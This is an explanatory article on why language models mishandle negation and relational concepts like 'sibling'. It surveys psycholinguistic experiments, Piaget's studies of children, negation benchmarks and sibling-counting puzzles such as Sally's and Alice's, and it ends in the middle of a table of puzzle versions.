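# Negation and Relational Concepts Such as "Sibling" in Language Models: Failures and Explanations

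## What negation and "sibling" require of a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Since 2019, researchers have reported that these models make errors with negation, the use of words such as "not" and "never" to deny something, and with relational concepts such as "sibling", which apply to a person only through that person's relation to somebody else. Early models completed sentences as if "not" were absent, and later ones miscounted brothers and sisters in short puzzles that most adults solve. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still make such errors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and found that they often give the same answer to a question and to its negation.

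Every human language has negation. *The role of motor inhibition in implicit negation processing* (2024) notes that law and ethics would be impossible without it, because following a rule means distinguishing what one ought to do from what one ought not to do.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software that runs the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

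P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training on a vast quantity of text adjusts the network's numerical weights until the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. Some older models, such as Google's BERT of 2018, learned instead to fill in a hidden token in the middle of a passage. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often with people's judgements of its answers. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It predicts the answer from text that includes those steps, so it can list the members of a family before it counts them.

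This procedure treats "not" like any other word. "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" differ only by that word, and the network has to learn weights that let it overturn the ranking of likely continuations. Word association makes this harder. "Robin" and "bird" often occur together and so predict each other, as the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger explained in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* (2023). She concluded that "the task of prediction is not equivalent to the task of understanding". That is true, but it does not show that a model trained on prediction must fail at negation, since a model that predicted text perfectly would also get negated sentences right. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gets a model that far in practice.

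### What "not" rules out

A negation cue is a word or prefix that negates, such as "not", "n't", "never" or the "un-" in "unhappy". Its scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. Quanta Magazine reported how chatbots in 2023 answered the question "What animals don't have paws or lay eggs, but have wings?" The scope of "n't" includes both having paws and laying eggs, and ends at "but". Denying "A or B" means denying both A and B, so a correct answer is an animal that has no paws, lays no eggs and has wings. The expected answer was bats. Google's Bard replied that there were no such animals. ChatGPT named bats but added flying squirrels and flying lemurs, which have no wings.

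Negation also reverses the direction of an inference. Anyone born in Hamburg was born in Germany, so anyone not born in Germany was not born in Hamburg. Someone not born in Hamburg, however, may still have been born in Germany. When Nora Kassner, one of the first researchers to test language models on negation, told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether Alice was born in Hamburg, it answered that it did not know.

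Negation is harder to handle when the model must answer a negated question. "What is the capital of Spain?" has one correct answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?", an example from Yoon and colleagues, rules out Madrid without indicating another answer. Logically, Paris, Barcelona and a shoe are all correct. A cooperative speaker would still name a city, so a good answer has to stay in the category the question suggests while rejecting the member it most strongly brings to mind. People seem to interpret negation in a similar way. Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023), in *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, observe that a speaker who says there is no dog here may be hinting at a set of plausible alternatives, such as a wolf. The hint comes from the conversation, since the negation itself doesn't specify any alternatives.

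### A relation with a negation inside it

Some concepts need only one thing to apply to. Whether a tomato is red depends on the tomato, and a logician writes this with one place to fill: Red(a). "Parent" has two places, and their order matters. If Parent(p, x) means that p is a parent of x, then Parent(x, p) must be false, since nobody is a parent of his or her own parent. "Sibling" has two places as well, and "parent" is enough to define it:

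Sibling(x, y) if and only if x ≠ y and there is some p such that Parent(p, x) and Parent(p, y).

The sibling relation is symmetric because swapping x and y leaves both conditions unchanged. If Ann is Tom's sibling, Tom is Ann's. Nobody is their own sibling, because when x and y are the same person, the first condition becomes x ≠ x, which is always false. The shared-parent condition would not rule this out, since every child shares a parent with himself or herself. The exclusion comes entirely from x ≠ y, which is a negation because it denies that x and y are the same person.

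The definition requires only one shared parent, so it includes half-siblings. This means the relation is not transitive, since Ann may share a mother with Tom, and Tom a father with Eve, while Ann and Eve have no parent in common. Family puzzles usually assume that all the children have the same two parents. "Brother" adds the condition that x is male, so it is not symmetric. Tom is Ann's brother, but she is his sister.

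To count Tom's brothers, a model has to find all the sons of his parents and then leave Tom out. In a family with n sons, each son has n − 1 brothers and each daughter has n. The Alice puzzle, which asks how many sisters a girl's brother has, also requires care about whom to include. The question about Spain is similar because the model has to keep track of Madrid in order to avoid it, just as it has to keep track of Tom in order to subtract him.

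### How people process negation

An old account in psychology holds that people understand a negated sentence by first retrieving its affirmative meaning and then using that meaning to decide what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues describe human negation this way and contrast it with what they find inside models, so it matters how good the evidence for this account is.

*Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983) reports the classic experiment. Volunteers read sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" a piece at a time and judged them true or false while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers focused on a negative voltage between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last term. This signal is closely related to the N400, which grows when a word fits badly with what came before. False sentences produced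 the more negative signal when they were affirmative, but true sentences did when they were negated. "Sparrow" and "vehicle" are a poor match with or without "not", and the early response apparently reflected that match regardless of the negation. The researchers concluded that readers deal with a negative only after they have understood the proposition it denies.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, found that how people process a negated word depends on the word. In their first experiment, Hebrew-speaking students read a description such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and then judged whether a behaviour fitted it. They were quicker to say that neatly folded clothes did not fit than to say that forgetting where he left his car keys did, as if "not tidy" had made them think of tidiness. Because the "not" might simply have primed them to press the key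 for "no", a second experiment separated words with a ready opposite, such as "tidy" and "messy", from words without one, such as "romantic" or "adventurous". Negation again brought the denied idea to mind when the word had no ready opposite, but when it had one, people could go straight to the opposite and store "not guilty" as "innocent".

In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) suspected that the earlier results were due to the choice of sentences. People use negation to reject something that might plausibly have been true, and nobody thinks a robin is a tree. So they compared natural negations ("With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous") with true but pointless ones ("Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous"). In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, as in affirmative sentences, which means that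 readers had processed the "not" immediately. In the pointless sentences, true and false words produced similar responses. Nieuwland and Kuperberg called their results "at odds with a two-step account", though they did not rule out two stages in some circumstances. Yoon and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as support for the two-step account.

Later work has not settled the argument. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (2019) describes an experiment by Dudschig and colleagues with German sentences about striped zebras and ladybirds. The N400 depended on how well the words fit together, whether or not the sentence was negated. This held even when the sentence opened with "It is not true that", which gave readers extra time to absorb the negation. In *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* (2024), Vanek,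 Matić Škorić and colleagues still wrote that "Opinions vary" on the question.

The safest reading is that people retrieve the affirmative meaning first when a negation appears without context and has no readily available opposite. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a negation of that kind, so the comparison with models may hold for it. But these experiments asked people to read or judge statements, not to give an alternative answer. Suppression is also not unique to models. Mayo and colleagues cite a 1989 study by MacDonald and Just, who proposed that a negation makes the denied concept less active in the reader's mind.

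### How children learn "brother"

Children stumble over the logic of "sibling", which adults find so easy that they rarely notice it. Early in the twentieth century, the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon asked children of about ten, as part of their intelligence scale, what was foolish in the sentence "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and myself". In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the same sentence and also questioned about 240 children between four and twelve, most of them about their own families.

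Their mistakes correspond to parts of the formal definition. Some of the younger children said that a brother is a boy and that all boys are brothers, which treats "brother" as a property, like "red". One nine-year-old held that only the second boy to be born is a brother. Others treated the relation as if it held in only one direction. A boy of eight and a half said that he had a brother, Arthur, and agreed that he was Arthur's brother, but still insisted that Arthur had no brother. Piaget remarked that such children use "brother" as they use "father", since one can have a father without being one. Some children broke the rule that x ≠ y. A four-year-old girl with a sister explained that her sister had no sister, and added, "I am my sister."

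Piaget asked the children how many brothers and sisters each of their own brothers and sisters had. Among four- and five-year-olds, 19% answered correctly, rising to 55% at eight and nine, 87% at ten and eleven, and 100% at twelve. Yet three quarters of six-year-olds could already say how many children were in their family. The children who answered incorrectly knew the facts, but in Piaget's view they could not yet see the family, themselves included, from a brother's point of view.

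Kinship was also an early test for neural networks. In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it then completed most of the remaining four. Some of its internal units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although nothing in the input labelled either. But the network had one input unit for each of the 24 people, so it could not process a sentence about a new family, as the puzzles for language models require.

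### Three readings of a wrong answer

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may be unable to process negation at all. Some older, specialised programs had this problem because, as Quanta Magazine explains, they deleted common function words such as "the", "a" and "not" before analysing a text. A language model does receive the word "not", so a missing ability would mean that training had never given the word its proper effect.

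Or the model may have the ability, but something else overrides it. It registers the "not", but its tendency to answer "Madrid" is stronger. Yoon and colleagues favour this explanation for the models they studied, which usually name something of the right kind when they do change their answer. Somewhat similarly, Piaget thought that a child confused by the three brothers problem would reason correctly if the same problem were presented as a game.

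The test may also be faulty. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a reader might think it was a mistake. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that people's own responses to true and false words became similar when the negation had no point. Binet and Simon had met the problem earlier, when they first asked children nonsensical questions without warning, such as why there is often a yellow dog when two men quarrel in the street. Even very intelligent children tried to answer. Binet and Simon blamed this largely on shyness and deference, and changed the test so that children knew there was something foolish to find. A faulty test can also give credit for a misunderstanding. Examiners accepted "You are not a sister" as a correct reply to the feminine version of the three-brothers sentence, but Piaget found that some children who gave this reply believed the speaker was nobody's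 sister.

The three readings can be true of the same model on different questions, and no single method separates them. Behavioural tests, especially with minimal pairs (two items that differ only in the feature under test), can expose a badly worded question and show when errors occur, but a missing ability and an overridden one may produce the same wrong answer. Inspecting a model's internals can show whether the "not" has left a trace in the computation and whether altering that trace changes the answer. Theory can establish what a given kind of network or training can or cannot achieve in principle, though a particular model may fall well short of that limit. Training experiments can show what it takes to remove a failure. A quick fix suggests that much of the ability was already there, unless the model has only learned a shortcut (a rule that gives the right answers on the test without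 the intended reasoning).

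## Tests of negation, from sentence completion to paired questions

### Completing "A robin is not a"

Researchers first tested negation in neural language models by having the models finish sentences. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) used material from a study by Fischler and colleagues, in which readers' early brain response was unaffected by "not". She paired each of 18 nouns, such as "robin", with one category that fit and one that did not, and used each pair with and without "not", making 72 sentences. Two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million adjustable weights, had to predict the last word. Ettinger checked whether they gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. For example, "bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a", but less probable after "A robin is not a".

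Both versions of BERT favoured the true ending in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. After "A robin is a", the larger version's five likeliest words were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". With "not" added, they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". The failure is not explained by BERT ignoring short words in general, because it did respond to others. When the sentence about a hammer ended in "an" instead of "a", its predictions switched from "tool" and "weapon" to "object" and "instrument", which begin with a vowel.

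BERT did better on negated sentences that people would naturally say. Ettinger added 16 items from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who had separated natural negations from true but pointless ones. In natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", the smaller version favoured the true ending 87.5% of the time and the larger one 100%. In pointless ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad", both scored 0% again. The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion, and Ettinger suspected that statements like the natural ones were more frequent in the training text. The larger version also had both "easy" and "difficult" among its five likeliest endings for the sentence about quitting, so it could favour the true ending without ruling out the false one.

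Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used a much larger set of 42,867 negated statements. They took fill-in-the-blank sentences from an existing test of factual knowledge, inserted "not" or a similar word, and compared how five models ranked the possible fillings with and without the negation. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also completed "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato".

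Kassner and Schütze's two measures give rather different impressions of how insensitive BERT was to negation. The correlation between a model's rankings of the vocabulary with and without "not" was above 85% for most models and groups of questions. As a check, they also compared questions that ought to have different answers, such as where Einstein was born and where Newton was born. In most groups, adding "not" changed the ranking less than swapping one person for another did. But the larger BERT's top word stayed the same in at most 54% of cases in any group. Some of the changes were sensible, such as the suggestion that Lexus is not owned by Ferrari. Others were nonsense, particularly for dates of birth, where phrases such as "not born in" are rare in ordinary text. In these tests, a repeated answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model failed than a changed answer is that it understood.

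A second experiment by Kassner and Schütze did not use negation. They put a distracting word in front of a statement that the larger BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can", for example, the model answered "talk". When the distractors were words to which the model already gave a fairly high probability, it lost between 30% and 100% of its correct answers, depending on the group of questions. The failures on negation may therefore come from a more general weakness, in which a related word nearby can outweigh the meaning of the sentence.

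Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements about 200 invented subjects. If a subject was good, it was also not bad. The model reproduced about 90% of the statements it had seen, but only about 20% of those it had to infer. When they fine-tuned BERT to label such sentences true or false, it scored 100% on new ones. The model's poor generalisation from balanced data suggests that the cause Kassner and Schütze suspected, the rarity of negated sentences in training text, cannot fully explain why models handle negation badly. The perfect score shows that BERT could learn the pattern from labelled examples, although choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than producing the missing word.

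### Giving the negation a context

In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected to the early tests on the grounds that a model that predicts text need not predict true text. People do say that birds cannot fly, for example when looking at an ostrich, or as a sarcastic reply to the claim that Barcelona cannot win the Champions League. They have much less reason to say that birds cannot breastfeed, although that is true. "Fly" may therefore be a good guess for the word after "Birds cannot", and predicting it does not prove that the model has missed the negation.

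Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore supplied the context themselves. A typical item is "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to", followed by a blank. "Sail" is wrong whatever the speaker had in mind, and a model needs no knowledge of the world to rule it out. To make the wrong answer a likely one, they chose the verb separately for each model and sentence. They first had the model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to". If its most likely verb was "draw", the test sentence said that Jessica does not like to draw. They also used less likely verbs, and varied names, professions and wording across 43 templates. Models generally repeated the verb less often after a negated first sentence than after an affirmative one, and Gubelmann and Handschuh drew a "much more optimistic" picture of how models understand negation.

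The optimism was partly due to the design. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, pointed out that the affirmative and negated versions differed in more than "not". One said that Jessica "tries to sail as often as possible" and the other that she "doesn't like to sail". Some versions also contained "So" or "However", which signal whether the next sentence will agree or contrast with the last. When Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without these connecting words, they found that adding "really" and "does" to the second sentence almost erased the effect of the negation. With "She likes to", the larger BERT repeated the verb in 24.6% of affirmative cases and 3.3% of negated ones. With "She really does like to", the figures were 100% and 96.3%.

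They found another flaw in the scoring. Given a description of a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, a model predicted that she likes to teach. Given one of a doctor who doesn't like to pad, it predicted that she likes to follow. The original test counted the second answer as a success because it avoided "pad", but the model hadn't predicted "pad" in the first case either, so avoiding it didn't require understanding negation.

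In their own version, Kletz and colleagues kept only items in which the model repeated the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to smoke." They then negated the first sentence, the second, or both. Negating just one rules the verb out, while negating both makes it natural again. As a further control, they added "very" instead of "not" to check whether any extra word would change the prediction. They tested two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a model of similar design. Only the larger RoBERTa behaved roughly as it should. Negation had little effect on the smaller BERT, while the larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls. All four models still ranked the ruled-out verb first in a significant number of items.

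The objection to the early results was partly right, because isolated sentences had made the models look worse than they were. At least one model could use a negation when the text made clear what it ruled out. But models still made errors where a reader could not mistake the meaning, so strange sentences were not the only problem. The controls also showed that a model can appear to follow "not" in a test when it is reacting to some other change in the wording.

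### Following a negation through a text

Many general language tests contain few negations, or negations that make no difference to the answer, as Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Thunder-NUBench*. A model can therefore score well on these tests without processing negation, so several groups have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in which the negation decides the answer.

*CondaQA* (2022), by Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, tests reading comprehension with 14,182 questions about passages that contain a negation. People can easily write questions that are answerable from a single telling word, so the design includes edited versions of each passage. One edit rewords the negated statement, another changes the scope of the negation, and a third removes the negation. The same question is asked about each version, and the right answer may or may not change. The strictest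 measure, consistency, gives credit only when a model answers correctly across a whole group of versions. A model that ignored the negation could be right about one version by luck, but would usually fail on another. The best model reached 42% consistency, against 81% for people. Some of the material is hard or disputable, as the human score shows, so models shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues tested true-or-false judgement instead, using *This Is Not a Dataset* (2023), a set of about 400,000 sentences stating common knowledge, many of them negated. They found that models relied on superficial cues, and that fine-tuning improved the results without fully solving the problem. Such sentences are easy to produce and score in large numbers, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the negation, applied it to the wrong part of the sentence,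 or lacked the relevant fact.

So and colleagues built their test to tell some of these errors apart. A model is given a sentence and must choose its logical negation from four options. The negation must be true whenever the original is false. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", it is that he did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. One wrong option is a local negation, which negates only part of the sentence: "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting." This conflicts with the original, but both are false if he did neither. Another is a contradiction without a negation cue. For example, "born in Italy" conflicts with "born in France", but both are false for somebody born in Spain. The last is a paraphrase of the original.

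The detailed error results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Without worked examples, it chose wrongly on 46% to 54% of the 1,261 test items, depending on the instructions and on how it gave its answer, compared with 75% for random guessing. Between 71% and 74% of its mistakes were local negations. When So and colleagues compared the probabilities of the complete sentences, only about 2% of the mistakes were paraphrases, which a model that ignored negation would be expected to choose. That share rose to between 11% and 14% when the model had to pick a lettered option, so some of the errors came from the format.

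Llama usually chose an answer containing a negation. Its main difficulty was scope, or choosing the answer that negated the right part of the sentence. It did worst on compound sentences like the one about the report, choosing the local negation for 48% to 59% of them. While preparing the test, So and colleagues had asked language models to write full negations, but the models often produced local ones, so people had to write the full negations instead. People who took the test did well on average, though not all of them found it easy. Ordinary speakers rarely need to negate a long sentence as precisely as the test requires, so a model can fail it and still handle "not" well enough in conversation.

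### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Models can score very differently on two wordings of the same negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical item, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is correct that he will probably be there. In the negated version, the question begins "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it not correct that". These two negated questions are logically equivalent, and the answer to both is "no".

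Accuracy across the 29 models was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". These figures include a second matched pair, "invalid" and "not valid". The gap was much larger for some of the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with "not", and Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 77.6% and 13.7%. Twenty-five models did better with the prefix, and the other four, all small, scored about the same or slightly better with "not".

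Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50%, so a score of 17.5% is too low to come from confusion. The model must be consistently interpreting the questions in some other way, and the obvious candidate is a rhetorical reading. Somebody who asks "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" may expect agreement, and a cooperative listener would say "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions and only 23.5% of the prefix questions. If the rhetorical reading counted as correct, its score would be 82.5%, slightly higher than its score with the prefix. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which probably accounts for much of the gap among the stronger models.

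The rhetorical reading may not explain all the errors. "Is it not probable that Savir will be there?" can be rhetorical too, yet the models scored 56.5% on questions of that form, about the same as with prefixes. They did worst on "Does it not follow that", scoring 29.2%, compared with 67.7% on "Does it follow that". Hasan and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from the position of "not" in the question than from the word itself. Their results don't show whether the models prefer the rhetorical reading of certain phrases or fail to work out the literal one. They could have tested this by asking the models to restate the question before answering.

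The same experiment shows how a bias toward answering "yes" can look like a failure with negation. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences when the question was affirmative. When the question was negated, making "no" the right answer, its accuracy fell to 16.0%. But it also rejected only 3.0% of the invalid inferences in affirmative questions, so it was answering "yes" to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and took the lower score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. Ten did when only affirmative questions were used, so negation was not the main source of the bias.

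All these figures are for quick answers. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in models that allowed it, used the lowest reasoning setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and took the first word of each response as the answer. They left open whether the errors persist when a model reasons through the question first.

### A question and its negation

Yoon and colleagues avoided the yes-or-no problem by using questions whose answer is a name or a thing. They took the questions from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the world, such as capitals and occupations. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds contain documents about invented people and places, which the model has to reason from. GQA and PTR contain questions about images. The researchers made up to four negated versions of each question, identical to the original except for the negation ("not", "n't",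 "never" or "by no means"). For example, "Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?", from PhantomWiki, became "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"

This procedure produced 126,756 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole original statement. It rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" could seem to be about every period of history. The remaining 105,048 examples form the benchmark, and Yoon and colleagues set aside about half of them for the final test.

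The scoring had three steps, and only cases that passed one step went on to the next. The first was accuracy on the original question. The second was the answer change rate, the share of correctly answered questions for which the model changed its answer when the question was negated. The third was whether the new answer was of the right type. For example, a model might correctly answer "blue" when asked the colour of a shirt. If it says "blue" again when asked what is not the colour of the shirt, it fails the second step. "Red" passes the second and third steps, while "cotton" passes the second but fails the third because it is not a colour. Without the first step, a model that did not know the shirt's colour could get credit for avoiding it.

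The table shows the averages Yoon and colleagues found. Google makes Gemma, Alibaba makes Qwen, Meta makes Llama, and the Allen Institute for AI makes OLMo. The number before "B" is how many billions of adjustable weights a model has.

| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed when negated | Changed answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
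| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B (text only) | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

Models therefore repeated the original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of the cases they had first answered correctly. The two commercial models answered more of the original questions correctly than the others, but were not clearly better at rejecting those answers. The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out images, and on the four text sources alone GPT-5.6 Luna's answer change rate would be 42.4%, lower than that of the much smaller OLMo. Rates also varied by source, with Claude Sonnet 5 changing its answer in 73.7% of cases on GQA's images and 34.9% on SynthWorlds.

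When models changed their answers, they nearly always stayed within the right category. This is strong evidence that they were doing more than reacting to an unfamiliar word, since a model confused by "not" would often produce something irrelevant. The third measure does not check whether the new answer is correct, but this matters little for most of these questions, because almost any other answer of the right type is correct. It could matter for occupations, because a model could give one of a person's occupations for the original question and another for the negated one, and receive credit for both.

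### Confidence and favourite answers

In the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when they negated the question. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. The strength and shape of the relationship differed between models. One would expect the opposite, since knowing the answer to a question ought to help a model exclude it when the question is negated.

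Models also tended to repeat the same answers to negated questions. For example, a model might answer "Paris" whenever it is asked to name a city that is not a given country's capital, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues identified each model's most frequent negated answer for each type of question, then compared cases where it was the answer to avoid with cases where it was not. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and source, models changed their answer less often when the most frequent answer was the one to avoid. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34.2% of the time in those cases and 53.2% of the time in the others.

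Part of that gap may arise because they identified the favourite by counting the model's answers in the test itself. If a model often repeats "football" when asked which sport somebody does not play, the repetitions can make "football" its most frequent negated answer. The cases where the favourite matches the original will then contain many repetitions because of how the favourite was chosen. Choosing the favourites on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another would reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues have separate evidence for such preferences from inside the models, so the bias is probably real, but these percentages may exaggerate it.

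The errors also depended on which negation cue the question contained. In an analysis of 400 factual questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 150 correctly with some cues and incorrectly with others, even though the fact to reject stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with an unreliable ability to process negation, but not with a complete inability.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

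A reader who thinks the "not" in this question is a mistake will answer "Madrid" to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues did not select questions for naturalness, and told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject one "merely because it is unusual in ordinary conversation". Assuming a mistake is more tempting when the original answer is more obvious, which could also explain some of the link with confidence. Yoon and colleagues had people check the questions and the scoring, but did not measure how often people repeat the original answer, so it is unclear how much of the 37.4% to 71.1% is a failure by human standards.

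The oddness of the questions is unlikely to explain all of the repetition. RippleEdits consists of unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where a reader has less reason to suspect a typing mistake. Both commercial models repeated themselves more often on these statements than they did on average. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 56.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 49.0%. But Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection still applies. Negative statements usually deny something that a listener might have believed, so "not a footballer" could be a plausible continuation even though Chiesa was a footballer.

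Before Yoon and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, they used it to check the negated questions, and kept only those it passed as having a clear negation with the right scope. The checking instructions explained that the negated question called for an answer that did not fit the original. When tested, the model still gave the original answer to about half of the negated questions whose original versions it had answered correctly. It could apparently identify the negation when asked to examine a question, but often failed to act on it when asked to answer. This fits better with the model having an ability that something else overrides than with it lacking the ability. It also fits a model that understood the words but assumed that the person asking had made a mistake.

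GPT-5.6 Luna scored whether answers had changed, including its own, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The scoring was probably still sound. Three of the researchers scored 240 examples by hand, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was repeated matched Luna's 98% of the time. They checked only answers from Gemma 3 12B, but it is not difficult to recognise that two short answers are the same.

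A bigger uncertainty is how much the models reasoned before answering. Yoon and colleagues describe how the open models chose their tokens, but do not state a reasoning setting for any of the eight models. A model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has made the problem easier. If the commercial models answered at once, their rates may be a poor guide to how they perform when they reason first, but if they did reason first, the failures are more serious.

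Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, so their results may not hold for stronger ones. A useful follow-up would give the same pairs to people and to stronger models, with the models' reasoning switched on and off. It would also tell half of them that the "not" is deliberate, much as Binet and Simon learned to warn children that a sentence contained something foolish. If the warning removed most of the repetitions, the fault would lie largely in the question. If only reasoning removed them, the models would have the knowledge they need but fail to use it when answering without reasoning.

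## Puzzles about counting brothers and sisters

### Sally and her three brothers

A girl's sisters are all the girls in her family except herself, so a question about sisters can require leaving someone out even when it doesn't contain the word "not". In 2023, most language models answered a riddle of this kind incorrectly. Sally, a girl, has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because the brothers all have the same two sisters and Sally is one of them.

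In *How to flummox generative AI with Sally and her sisters*, Corbidge (2023) reported that Vince Vatter, a mathematician at the University of Florida, had shared replies from about 60 models, nearly all of them wrong. The most common answer was six, which comes from multiplying three brothers by two sisters, as if the brothers had no sisters in common. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered two, the number of sisters each brother has, without subtracting Sally herself.

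Some models wrote down the key fact but did not use it in their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote that Sally was one of each brother's sisters, but concluded that she had three sisters. When prompted to think step by step, it identified the two sisters as Sally and one other girl, but then multiplied by three and answered six.

Each of these replies was a single attempt, and a model's answer can vary between attempts. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that solved the riddle when it opened the conversation, but gave a very different answer when the user first asked how it was going. One conversation of each kind is too few to tell whether the greeting mattered or the model was inconsistent. Measuring a model's reliability requires asking the riddle many times and changing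 the numbers so that the model cannot succeed by remembering one answer.

### Alice and her brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) did both in *Alice in Wonderland* with a similar puzzle, in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The researchers were mainly at LAION, a non-profit AI research group, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. They later published an expanded version in a journal as *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026).

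Suppose Alice has N = 3 brothers and M = 6 sisters. The family then has seven girls, including Alice. Each of her brothers has seven sisters, one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister but not her own. In general, each brother has M + 1 sisters, whatever the value of N. Sally's riddle instead gives the number of sisters each brother has, and subtracting one gives the number Sally has.

The usual wrong answer is M, the number of sisters Alice has. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave this answer when Alice had four sisters and one brother. It correctly wrote that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but it left out Alice herself and concluded that he has as many sisters as she does. The prompt included an instruction to double-check the work, and the model wrote that it could find no mistakes.

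*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes the missing step as a change of perspective from Alice's position in the family to her brother's. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), which proposes a more structured way for models to write out their reasoning, puts this change on its own line. In its example, Alice has three sisters, and the line reads "3 + Alice herself".

Models can also answer M because of a different mistake, so the number alone does not show which mistake a model has made. Meta's Llama 3 70B, told that Alice had four brothers and a sister, took the sister to be Alice herself and answered that each brother had one sister. This breaks the rule that nobody is their own sibling. A four-year-old broke the same rule by telling Piaget, "I am my sister."

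### The same puzzle with different numbers

Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions of the puzzle:

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

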